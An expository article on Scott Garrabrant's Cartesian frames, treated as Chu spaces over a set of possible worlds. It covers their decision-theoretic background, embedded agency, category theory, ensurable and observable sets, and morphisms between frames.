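# Cartesian frames as Chu spaces over a set of possible worlds

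## Background: agents, environments, possible worlds and a little category theory

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of the choices open to an agent. It consists of the agent's options, the environment's options, and a map that assigns a possible world to each pair of one agent option and one environment option. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced frames in 2020. He intended them to replace an older model in which an agent and an environment exchange signals across a fixed boundary. Mathematicians have known the underlying object since 1979 and call it a Chu space. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, gave it another name because he interprets it as being about agency, and because that interpretation raises different mathematical questions.

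### The decision matrix

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is something the agent might do, each column is a condition outside the agent's control, and each cell holds the outcome of that act under that condition. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma traces the convention to Leonard Savage's 1954 work. Her example is someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The rows are going and staying at home, and the columns are a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one. The top row holds life on a boat without storm damage and life on a boat with it. The bottom row holds "life as usual" twice, since the state of the boat doesn't affect someone who stays at home.

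*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) leads into its definition with a more contentious case, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it guessed that the agent would take both.

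| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two standard principles of rational choice conflict in this table, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In each column the lower cell is $1,000 better than the upper one, so the principle of dominance favours taking both boxes. Expected utility, computed from the probability of each column given the act, favours taking only one. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100 and utility is just money, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

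Both sides of that dispute accept the same table. It leaves out the predictor's accuracy and includes the $1,001,000 cell even if the predictor never errs. A Cartesian frame is a table of this kind with nothing added, so the frame for Newcomb's problem favours neither answer. Garrabrant deliberately sets aside what an agent does and what it should do, and describes his aim as "a calculus of what the agent could do". He assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options. One can add utilities and facts about actual behaviour later, and Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over the environment's options among the things the theory still needs.

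### Possible worlds, coarse and fine

A frame uses possible worlds in place of the decision matrix's outcomes. The idea comes from philosophy, where a possible world is a complete way things could have gone, or what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* calls "a single, maximally inclusive, all-encompassing situation". The actual world is one of many possible worlds.

Frames need much less than this. The theory starts from a set W of possible worlds, and the modeller chooses how detailed W is. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, one set of worlds distinguishes only whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch. A finer set also distinguishes red socks from yellow ones, which splits the sandwich world into at least two. The elements of W may even be numbers representing how much someone likes an outcome. A world can be a snapshot or a whole history, and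 most of Garrabrant's examples make sense either way.

How much detail to include is an old problem in decision theory. Savage wanted outcomes to include everything that might matter to the agent. The decision theorist James Joyce later turned this into a test, which Thoma reports: if some further circumstance would make the agent like an outcome more or less, the description of the outcome is incomplete. Thoma calls her own boat table "hopelessly underspecified" by this test, since the traveller also cares about having enough money for the year. A table that passes the test (Savage's "grand world") is too large for anyone to use. People therefore work with "small worlds", which lump many detailed possibilities together, and they need a reason to believe that the best act in the small table is also the best in the large one. Frames allow tables at different levels of detail to exist side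 by side and give an exact account of how one turns into the other, but they do not give a reason to believe that the best act stays the same.

### The model that frames are meant to replace

Much theoretical work on artificial agents uses a model with more structure than a table. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls it the cybernetic agent model. The agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action yₖ, which depends on all earlier actions and perceptions. The environment then returns a perception xₖ, which depends on the same history and on yₖ. A rule p, the agent's policy, determines all of the agent's actions, and in the simplest case a function q determines all of the environment's responses. Hutter depicts p and q as two idealised computers joined by two tapes, one carrying actions and the other carrying perceptions. Each computer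 also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

Each pair (p, q) of a policy and an environment produces exactly one sequence of actions and perceptions. So the cybernetic model already contains a decision matrix, with policies as rows, environments as columns and complete histories in the cells. Hutter remarks on the symmetry between the two sides, which he breaks by adding rewards to only one of them. He does this because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to decide what counts as good.

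AIXI is the agent that Hutter builds on this model. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a short program can generate, and picks actions for the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei interacts with the game only through the screen and the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. They call such agents dualistic. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her surroundings and made of the same stuff, and she can reason about and alter herself.

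It is unclear what a choice is for Emmy. If she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the usual formula for the value of taking the five requires dividing by zero. Alexei avoids this problem because his game is a function, so he can ask what output any button press would give.

Garrabrant objects that the traditional models treat the agent and the environment as primitives, joined by a simple and stable input-output relation. He also objects that they assume one particular way of dividing the world into variables and have no means of switching to another division or level of description.

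Speech illustrates the complaint about boundaries, because the cybernetic model requires someone to decide in advance whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. Garrabrant would rather ask which facts about the world the agent can force to be true, and these can include facts about both mouths and words. Companies raise the same difficulty, because a model with one boundary has to pick one of several possible agents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a corporation can be one agent at one level of description, while at another the agents are its sales department and its finance department, or a single assistant who belongs to both the corporation and the sales department.

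The complaint about variables applies to Judea Pearl's theory of causality as well as to Hutter. In Pearl's theory, the modeller starts with a list of variables and their joint probabilities, and works out from these which variables could cause which others. Garrabrant admires the method but wants to use it without starting from such a list. He would start from a bare set of worlds and derive the variables, or work with several incompatible sets of variables at once. He also wants to derive time, observation and action from the structure of the table.

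Cartesian frames remove only part of the dualism. Inside any one frame, the agent is as separate from its environment as Alexei is from his game, as Garrabrant admits. But many frames can be defined over the same set of worlds, each dividing agent from environment differently, and no division is the true one. This answers the complaint about boundaries. It helps much less with Emmy and her two bills, because a frame assumes free choice among the rows, which is what she has trouble making sense of.

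Other researchers have approached the problem by altering AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite, and review several repairs. One of them, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. The most extreme proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the agent as just some bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Frames keep more structure than Orseau and Ring's proposal, while still letting the modeller move the boundary between agent and environment.

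### From forum posts to a paper

Garrabrant published the theory as a sequence of twelve posts, *Cartesian Frames*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, between 22 October and 11 November 2020. His slides for a talk on 25 October, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (2020), list three "conceptual parents": Hutter's agent model, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

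The paper of the same name followed in September 2021. Garrabrant wrote it with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, both of the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine, and MIRI funded the research. The paper is written for philosophers and presents only a fragment of the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use matrices in the main text, the form decision theorists know best, and put most of the category theory in an appendix, whereas the posts use categories almost from the start.

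### Categories, with sets as the example

A category consists of objects and arrows, or morphisms, between them. The standard example is Set, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. Two arrows f: X → Y and g: Y → Z compose to give an arrow g ∘ f: X → Z, which for functions means "apply f, then g". Composition must be associative, so that h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. Every object X must also have an identity arrow id_X that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. In Set, id_X is the function that sends each element of X to itself.

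Cartesian frames over a fixed W are also the objects of a category. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) checks the category laws in a few lines, because an arrow between frames is a pair of ordinary functions and composition of functions is associative.

An arrow f: X → Y is an **isomorphism** if some arrow g: Y → X undoes it in both directions, so that g ∘ f = id_X and f ∘ g = id_Y. In Set, the isomorphisms are the one-to-one correspondences. For example, the sets {rain, sun} and {0, 1} are isomorphic, and category theorists treat them as interchangeable for most purposes.

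**Opposite category.** The opposite of a category has the same objects, with every arrow reversed. An arrow from Y to X in Setᵒᵖ is therefore a function from X to Y. Reversing the arrows can change a category's structure. In Set, the empty set is *initial*, meaning that there is exactly one function from it to any given set, and a one-element set is *terminal*, meaning that there is exactly one function to it from any given set. These roles swap in Setᵒᵖ. In Set, no other object has an arrow to the initial object, since a nonempty set has no function into the empty set. In Setᵒᵖ, the initial object is the one-element set, and every nonempty set has an arrow to it. Set and its opposite therefore have different shapes, whereas the category of frames has the same shape as its opposite.

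A **functor** maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows while preserving endpoints, identities and composition. For example, one functor from Set to itself sends a set X to the set of pairs (x, heads) and (x, tails) for x in X, and sends a function f to the function that applies f to the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. A functor from Set to Setᵒᵖ reverses the direction of functions. One such functor sends each set to the collection of its subsets. If f maps each day to its weather, the induced function maps sets of weathers to sets of days, sending {rain} to the set of rainy days. This second example is the more important one here because arrows between frames pair a forward function with a backward one.

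The **product** of sets A and B is the set A × B of pairs (a, b), with two projections that pick out the first and second entries. For any set Z with functions f: Z → A and g: Z → B, exactly one function from Z to A × B gives back f and g when followed by the projections. It sends z to (f(z), g(z)). This property determines A × B up to isomorphism and can be stated without mentioning elements, so category theory also uses it to define products in categories whose objects are not sets.

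**Coproduct.** Reversing the arrows in that definition gives the coproduct. In Set this is the disjoint union A ⊔ B, which keeps separate copies of any element the two sets share. Functions f: A → Z and g: B → Z combine into exactly one function A ⊔ B → Z, which applies f to the elements from A and g to the elements from B. A set of two elements and a set of three have a product with six elements and a coproduct with five.

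The coproduct of two frames uses both constructions. In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca can either play chess at a board or put her plate on it and have lunch. Her options are the disjoint union of the chess moves and the lunch options, since she will choose one option from one of the two lists. Each of her environment's options is a pair, with one response for chess and one for lunch, because she could choose either.

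## The three parts of a frame: agent options, environment options and the evaluation map

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. The elements of A are the agent's options and the elements of E are the environment's options. The evaluation map · takes an agent option a and an environment option e to a single possible world, a · e. The frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in each cell.

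A and E can be any sets, including infinite or empty ones. But · must assign exactly one world to each pair, and so to each cell of the matrix. The columns must therefore represent chance and hidden facts. If an umbrella might break in the rain, and W distinguishes a wet agent from a dry one, the modeller needs one rain column in which the umbrella breaks and another in which it holds.

### An umbrella, the weather and a meteor

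The main example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has two environment options, rain (r) and sun (s). The agent chooses to carry an umbrella (u) or not (n) without knowing the weather. There are four worlds, W = {ur, us, nr, ns}, where ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, and so on.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

If the agent sees the weather before deciding, W and E stay the same, but each agent option becomes a policy that fixes what the agent does in each kind of weather. With two kinds of weather and two responses to each, there are four policies. The row u ↔ r means "carry an umbrella if and only if it rains".

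| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u ↔ r | ur | ns |
| u ↔ s | nr | us |

The agent's knowledge of the weather appears only as the two extra rows. Garrabrant bases his definition of observation on this. An agent can observe whether the world lies in a set S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that gives the same world as a₀ in every column where a's world is in S, and the same world as a₁ in every other column. The four-row frame meets this condition for rain, S = {ur, nr}, but the two-row frame does not, because it has no row that matches u in the rain and n in the sun.

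The four rows have equal standing in the frame, although u and n may look like the real options and the other two like combinations of them. Garrabrant points out that one can just as well start from "match the rain" and "match the sun". Always carrying an umbrella is then the complicated policy: match the rain if it rains, and match the sun if it's sunny. If we exchange the names us and ns throughout the four-row matrix, we get the same four rows, but the constant policies and the conditional ones have traded places. u looks simpler than u ↔ r only because of the meaning that the modeller gives to the worlds.

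The last version adds a column m, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, and a fifth world, also called m.

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u ↔ r | ur | ns | m |
| u ↔ s | nr | us | m |

Every cell must contain a world, so the agent's absence appears as a column with the same entry in every row. An agent that was alive but powerless would produce the same column, so non-existence and lack of influence look the same in a frame. The agent also counts as able to "observe" whether the meteor strikes, although it doesn't exist in the world where the meteor strikes. Garrabrant admits that this is odd. It follows because observing something, in his sense, only means being able to make one's choice depend on it, and in the meteor column every choice leads to the same world.

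### Rows as ways the agent can be

Garrabrant calls the elements of A "possible agents", or ways the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling them actions or outputs. He thinks of A as the agent before it chooses and of an element a as the agent afterwards.

A row specifies what the agent would do under every column, whereas an action is only what the agent does under the column that obtains. For example, an agent with policy u and an agent with policy u ↔ r both carry an umbrella on a rainy day, but their policies are different rows because they would behave differently in the sun. Calling a row an "output" would also bring back the fixed boundary that frames are meant to replace.

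The 2021 paper does call A a set of acts. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, for whom an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The fit is looser than they suggest. A proposition corresponds to a set of worlds, whereas a row assigns a world to each column. Take the matching-pennies frame, named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ:

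| | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₁ |
| a₁ | w₁ | w₀ |

The two rows are different options, but they contain the same two worlds, so choosing a₀ guarantees the same propositions about the world as choosing a₁.

### Columns as choices or as uncertainty

One can also read the columns as choices, which the environment makes just as the agent chooses a row. This reading is natural when the environment contains other people. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, uses a sports team as an example. If the agent is the whole team, the environment is the playing field and the opposing team. If the agent is one player, the environment also includes that player's teammates.

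On the other reading, one column is the actual one and the agent doesn't know which. Garrabrant describes the agent as uncertain about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". A column is exactly this kind of function. The column for an environment option e maps A to W by sending each a to a · e. The rain column sends carrying an umbrella to ur and leaving it at home to nr. It contains more than the fact that it is raining, since it gives a result for every option, including those the agent doesn't take.

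The theory applies only once the modeller has decided which columns to draw, and this decision matters in Newcomb's problem. The usual table has one column for a full opaque box and one for an empty box. A modeller who thought that the predictor never erred, and that its guess depended on the agent's choice, could instead draw a single column, with $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. That frame is equally good, and its agent has nothing to be uncertain about.

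The two readings give the same mathematics, but "possible" changes its meaning between them. A possible agent is one that the agent is able to be, while a possible environment may just be one that the agent can't rule out. This difference becomes awkward when one swaps A and E, which the definition allows.

### Worlds that repeat and worlds that never occur

A function is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The evaluation map of the two-row umbrella frame is injective, so knowing which world came about is enough to work out both the row and the column. When the map is not injective, W omits some information about how the world came about. The four-row frame has eight cells but only four worlds, each of which occurs twice, so someone who knows that the world is ur can infer that it rained, but not whether the agent's policy was u or u ↔ r.

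Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. In their example, numbers for how much she likes each outcome take the place of possible worlds.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The highway row repeats 5 because weather doesn't slow the highway down. The seaside road also gives 5 under cloud, when the driver arrives on time but misses the view. Someone who learns only that the world is 5 therefore can't tell which road she took or what the weather was like. Someone who learns that the world is m knows that it came from the meteor column, but still can't tell which road she took.

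A function is *surjective* if it reaches every element of its target set, and the evaluation map need not do this either. The **image** of a frame is the set of worlds that it does reach, those that occur somewhere in the matrix:

Image(C) = {w ∈ W : a · e = w for some a ∈ A and e ∈ E}.

Suppose someone rules out the meteor and deletes its column but keeps all five worlds in W. The image is then {ur, us, nr, ns}. The world m is still in W, but no combination of agent option and environment option leads to it. Deleting m from W as well would leave the matrix unchanged but produce a frame over a different set. Morphisms, the maps that relate frames to each other, exist only between frames over the same set, so a modeller who wants to compare an agent's situation before and after ruling out the meteor has a reason to keep m in W.

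Garrabrant gives two reasons for the name "Cartesian frame", and the second is connected with the failure of injectivity. The first reason is philosophical. The agent is as separate from its environment as a Cartesian soul is from the physical world, but only within a "frame" that the modeller imposes. The second reason is mathematical. The evaluation map is defined on the Cartesian product A × E, the set of all pairs, and several pairs can give the same world. Similarly, a *frame* in linear algebra may contain redundant vectors, so one vector can have several sets of coordinates, whereas a basis gives each vector exactly one. Garrabrant offers this only as an analogy. It does not extend to surjectivity, because a frame in linear algebra must span the whole space, while an evaluation map can miss much of W.

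### What the agent can ensure

A set of worlds represents a property of the world. The set {ur, us}, for instance, is the property that the agent has an umbrella. A set S is **ensurable** in a frame if some agent option leads to a world in S whatever the environment option is:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∈ S for all e ∈ E}.

In the matrix, this means that every entry in at least one row is in S. In the two-row umbrella frame, u leads to a world in {ur, ns} only if it rains, and n only if it's sunny, so {ur, ns} is not ensurable.

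A set of worlds is ensurable exactly when it contains every world in at least one row. The two-row umbrella frame has seven ensurable sets.

| Ensurable set | Property | Row that ensures it |
|---|---|---|
| {ur, us} | umbrella | u |
| {nr, ns} | no umbrella | n |
| {ur, us, nr} | umbrella or rain | u |
| {ur, us, ns} | umbrella or sun | u |
| {nr, ns, ur} | no umbrella or rain | n |
| {nr, ns, us} | no umbrella or sun | n |
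| W | anything at all | u or n |

Nine of W's sixteen subsets are not ensurable: the empty set, the four sets with one world each, and the four pairs that mix worlds from both rows. Two of those pairs, {ur, ns} and {us, nr}, become ensurable once the agent can see the weather, which raises the number of ensurable sets from seven to nine. The other two pairs, "it rains" and "it's sunny", are still not ensurable. Ensurable sets always stay ensurable when rows are added, but adding columns can change that.

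The meteor frame also has nine ensurable sets. All of them contain m, so the agent can't ensure that it will exist. It can ensure {ur, us, m}, the property that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

Garrabrant calls a set *controllable* if the agent can ensure it and can ensure its complement. In the two-row frame, the controllable sets are {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. The meteor frame has none, since m can't belong to both a set and its complement. He uses controllable sets to replace outputs, but grants that ensurable sets could be used instead. This would avoid the strange result that an agent has no outputs just because it might never have existed.

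### What the triple leaves out

A frame contains no probabilities, so a column in which a meteor strikes removes the agent's control just as completely whether the strike has a one-in-a-billion chance or is nearly certain. An agent that can bring about S in every column except a very unlikely one still counts as unable to ensure S.

A frame also has no utility function, though Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be easier to add than probability. A utility function assigns a number to each world, so applying it to every cell turns a matrix of worlds into a matrix of values like the driver's. With one such function for the agent and another for the environment, the result looks like the normal form of a two-player game.

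A frame doesn't contain time either. The four-row umbrella matrix doesn't show that the weather came before the decision, and a reader has to infer it from the policies. Garrabrant hopes to recover some of this order from the matrix itself. In one of his first theorems, he proves that no set is both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose a set S were both. Because S is controllable, there would be a row wholly inside S and another wholly outside it. Because S is observable, there would also be a row that copies the outside row when its own world is in S and the inside row when it isn't. In any column, that row's world would be in S exactly if it were not in S, which is a contradiction. Garrabrant takes this as a hint of an arrow of time, with what an agent can observe coming before what it can control.

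A frame does not describe how the agent chooses. Shah says that one cannot apply it directly to deterministic physical laws, because it takes free choice as given. In his view, a frame describes agency from the inside, for a modeller who has already decided to treat some part of the world as making choices. He illustrates this with an unnatural frame in which the agent is the Earth's atmosphere. Its options are to trap sunlight or not, and its environment is the ice sheets, which melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does and neutral otherwise. This meets the definition as well as the umbrella example does, but Shah says nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. So he warns readers not to expect the theory to tell them how to find agents inside a neural network.

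## Morphisms: how one frame maps to another

A modeller with two frames over the same set of worlds will usually want to compare them. One frame might describe an agent before it learns something, for example, and the other the same agent afterwards. The theory compares frames by means of morphisms. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. A **morphism** from C to D is a pair of functions, g: A → B and h: F → E, such that

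g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every a in A and every f in F.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this equation the adjointness condition. The definition is standard for Chu spaces, and many mathematicians call these morphisms Chu transforms.

### Why h runs backward

The function g maps options of C's agent to options of D's agent, while h maps environments in the opposite direction, from F to E. If h ran from E to F instead, the equation would be g(a) ⋆ h(e) = a · e. This makes sense, and it amounts to finding a copy of C's matrix inside D's, perhaps with some rows or columns merged. But D may have other columns outside the copy, and the equation would not constrain them.

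Let C be the two-row umbrella frame and D the four-row frame with the meteor, both over the same five worlds. If both functions went from C to D, C would map into D, with umbrella going to umbrella, rain to rain and so on. But C's agent can make sure that it has an umbrella, and D's agent can't, because a meteor might strike. The map would therefore not preserve what the agent can ensure, which is the property that matters here.

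The backward map h must send each column f of D to a column of C that yields the same worlds. No column of C contains m, so h cannot send the meteor column to any of them, and there is no morphism from C to D.

Topology has the same pattern. Van Benthem (2000) points out in *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* that a continuous function carries points forward and open sets backward, because the points it sends into a given open set form an open set.

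Morphisms compose. Suppose (g₀, h₀) is a morphism from C to D, and (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from D to a third frame K = (P, Q, ⋄). The composite is (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁), the rule that de Paiva and Pratt (2006) give for Chu spaces in general. The forward functions go from A to B to P, and the backward functions go from Q to F to E. For any a in A and q in Q,

g₁(g₀(a)) ⋄ q = g₀(a) ⋆ h₁(q) = a · h₀(h₁(q)).

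The left-hand equality is the adjointness condition for (g₁, h₁), applied to the option g₀(a). The right-hand equality is the condition for (g₀, h₀), applied to the column h₁(q). The composite therefore also meets the condition.

### Filling in a crossword

To see whether a morphism from C to D exists, it is easier to look for one table than for two functions at once. Any such morphism produces a table, called its *matrix*, with a row for each option of C's agent and a column for each option of D's environment. The cell for a and f holds the world g(a) ⋆ f, which is also a · h(f). Row a of the matrix is therefore identical to row g(a) of D, and column f is identical to column h(f) of C.

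One can also go from the table to the morphism. Suppose that every row of some A × F table occurs as a row of D, and that every column occurs as a column of C. For each a, let g(a) be an option of D's agent whose row matches the table's row a. For each f, let h(f) be an option of C's environment whose column matches the table's column f. Then g(a) ⋆ f and a · h(f) both equal the table's entry at a and f, so (g, h) is a morphism. In short:

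**A morphism from C to D exists exactly when some A × F table has every row among D's rows and every column among C's columns.**

Finding a morphism from C to D is like solving a crossword puzzle whose letters are possible worlds. D supplies the allowed across words, and C supplies the allowed down words. The comparison comes from the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who studied square tables of zeros and ones with a single word list for both directions. Bergman and Nielsen (2015) call such a table a "crossword" in *On Vaughan Pratt's crossword problem*.

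A filled crossword sometimes corresponds to more than one morphism. For example, if D has two identical rows, g can use either. Garrabrant calls morphisms with the same filled crossword *homotopic*. Droste and Zhang (2010), in *Bifinite Chu Spaces*, prove that g determines h if C has no repeated columns, and that h determines g if D has no repeated rows. When both conditions hold, each filled crossword corresponds to exactly one morphism.

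In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the driver choosing between the seaside road and the highway discovers a third road, through the countryside, that has a nice view and is fast in any weather.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let D be this frame, and let C be the old frame, which has only the top two rows. The obvious morphism from C to D sends each old road and each kind of weather to itself, so its matrix is the same as C's.

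There is no morphism from D to C. Such a morphism would require a three-row table in which each row is either 1, 5, 7 or 5, 5, 5 and each column is a column of D. But every column of D has a 6 at the bottom, and neither permitted row contains a 6.

There is a second morphism from C to D. Every column of C ends in 5, so the bottom row of the table must be 5, 5, 5. The top row can be 1, 5, 7, as in the obvious morphism, but it can also be 5, 5, 5, because a 5 above a 5 is C's column for cloud. In the second morphism, g sends both roads to the highway and h sends all weather to cloud.

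### Playing another agent's game

Garrabrant gives two readings of morphisms in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*. In one, a morphism is an interface through which C's agent can interact with D's environment. When the agent picks an option a, the interface passes g(a) to D. When D's environment supplies f, the interface presents it to the agent as h(f). The agent, which thinks it is still in C, expects the world a · h(f), and the actual result is g(a) ⋆ f. By the adjointness condition these are the same world, so the agent can keep acting as if it were in C. D's environment, in turn, encounters only options that D's agent could have chosen.

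The driver's second morphism is a rather deceptive interface. She believes it's cloudy and chooses the seaside road, but the interface sends her down the highway in bright sunshine. She gets a 5, as she expected. Morphisms are easier to find when the worlds are coarser, and this one exists only because the worlds in this example are numbers. If W distinguished a drive along the coast from a drive along the highway, the second morphism would not exist, though the obvious one still would.

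Garrabrant notes that two large frames filled with worlds at random will typically have no morphism between them. A morphism requires a match between the two tables that needs some explanation, such as one agent being an earlier or better-informed version of the other.

### Comparing strength

Garrabrant also interprets a morphism from C to D to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This is easiest to see when g and h are both injective, because one can then treat A as a subset of B and F as a subset of E. D's agent then has all the options of C's agent, and perhaps more, and faces no additional columns.

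His main example is a student with a test the next day. If she ignores the test, she gets a C+ for certain. If she stays up late to study, she may oversleep. Suppose she gets a D if she oversleeps, and otherwise gets an A if her teacher is typical or a B if her teacher is unusually demanding.

| | Oversleeps | Typical teacher | Demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | D | A | B |
| Ignore the test | C+ | C+ | C+ |

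Yesterday she could also have copied another student's answers and been sure of an A+, but she decided not to cheat. Her frame yesterday therefore had a third row, with A+ in every column, and there is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's. She was stronger yesterday, in the sense that she could have done anything she can do today.

Now suppose the teacher is demanding. If the student knew this, her frame would lack the middle column. There is also a morphism from her current frame to this one, because a student who knows the teacher is demanding can still follow any plan she could have made without knowing it. Garrabrant describes the missing column as a promise from the environment.

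There is no morphism in either direction between yesterday's frame and the better-informed frame. For a morphism from yesterday's frame, every column of the crossword would have to contain an A+, which the better-informed student can't get. For a morphism in the other direction, the crossword's row for studying would have to match one of yesterday's rows and have three entries, using only D and B, but yesterday's frame has no such row. The order of strength therefore leaves some pairs of agents unranked, such as the student who could cheat and the student who knows her teacher.

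A stronger agent is not necessarily better off, since Garrabrant acknowledges that the environment options it loses may have been good ones. For example, the student who learns that her teacher is demanding has lost the column in which studying earned her an A. In a zero-sum game, he thinks the agent does gain, because the environment is an opponent and every option the environment loses is one fewer threat.

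Apart from duplicate rows and columns, every morphism removes some columns and adds some rows. Garrabrant observes that the matrix of a morphism from C to D is itself a frame, with agent options A and environment options F, and that the morphism factors through it. The step from C to the matrix leaves the rows unchanged and keeps only the columns that h uses, possibly repeating some. The step from the matrix to D leaves the columns unchanged and adds any rows that g missed, possibly merging identical ones.

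### The handshake

This also explains how interpreting morphisms in terms of strength can mislead. In another of Garrabrant's examples, if the agent and the environment both reach out, they shake hands and the world is w₁. Otherwise, the world is w₀.

| | Reach out | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Reach out | w₁ | w₀ |
| Hold back | w₀ | w₀ |

There are morphisms in both directions between the handshake frame and a frame with one row and one column, whose only entry is w₀. One goes from the handshake frame to the single-cell frame. Its table has two rows and one column, and both entries are w₀, which matches the right-hand column above. The other goes from the single-cell frame to the handshake frame. Its table has one row and two columns, and both entries are also w₀, which matches the bottom row.

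Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other. Yet the frames describe different situations, because neither has any duplicate rows or columns to remove and w₁ is possible in only one of them. The composite morphism from the handshake frame to the single cell and back sends both of the agent's options to holding back.

Garrabrant says his slogan conflates two kinds of strength, having more options and facing fewer environments. The agent of the handshake frame is stronger in the first sense because it has a choice, while the agent with a single cell is stronger in the second because its environment can do less to interfere. The two kinds of strength usually go together, but here each agent has only one of them over the other.

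The example generalizes. A frame has a morphism to the single cell whenever one of its columns contains only w₀, and a morphism from the single cell whenever one of its rows contains only w₀. A frame with a million rows and a million columns can meet both conditions, whatever the rest of its matrix contains, and it then ties with the single cell, whose agent has no choices. The two agents can guarantee the same things, since in both frames the ensurable sets are exactly those that contain w₀. But an agent that wants w₁ would much rather be in the handshake frame, where there is at least a chance of it. The existence of a morphism is therefore a poor guide to what an agent might achieve with a cooperative environment.

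### What carries over

If there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, then D's agent is at least as strong as C's in what it can guarantee, because every set ensurable in C is also ensurable in D. To prove this, suppose that S is ensurable in C, so some option a of C's agent has a · e in S for every e in E. For any f in F, the world g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in S because h(f) is in E. The option g(a) therefore ensures S in D. Applying this result to a set and its complement shows that every set controllable in C is also controllable in D.

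A morphism from C to D gives D's agent a way to imitate anything C's agent could do, which Garrabrant compares to strategy-stealing. This requires more than D's agent being able to ensure every set that C's agent can, since two frames can have the same ensurable sets without any morphism between them.

A morphism need not preserve the agent's ability to observe something. For example, the agent in the four-row umbrella frame can see whether it's raining. Suppose a new frame adds a fifth row, in which the agent wears a raincoat whatever the weather. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one because the new frame only adds a row. But the new agent has no policy of wearing the raincoat in the rain and carrying the umbrella in the sun, so under Garrabrant's definition it can't observe whether it's raining.

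Van Benthem gave a general explanation of why one property survives and the other fails, for Chu spaces with two worlds, 0 and 1. He treated these spaces as models for first-order logic, in which statements about rows and columns can use "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". He singled out the *flow formulas*, which combine the basic statements a · e = 1 and a · e = 0 using only "and", "or", "there is a row" and "for every column". The statement that {1} is ensurable is a flow formula: there is a row a such that, for every column e, a · e = 1. The definition of observation begins with "for any two rows", which a flow formula can't contain.

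Morphisms preserve flow formulas. The adjointness condition proves this for the basic statements, and it extends directly to formulas built with "and" and "or". If C has a row with some property, then g sends it to a row of D with that property. If all columns of C have some property, then so does every column f of D, because h(f) is a column of C. The argument fails for "for every row" because D may have rows outside the image of g.

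Van Benthem proves the harder converse, that every morphism preserves a first-order statement only if the statement is logically equivalent to a flow formula. In one of his examples, from topology, the flow property is that every open set around a point meets some given open set, and continuous functions preserve it in the appropriate sense. The Hausdorff property, that any two different points have non-overlapping open sets around them, is not a flow property, and continuous functions can destroy it.

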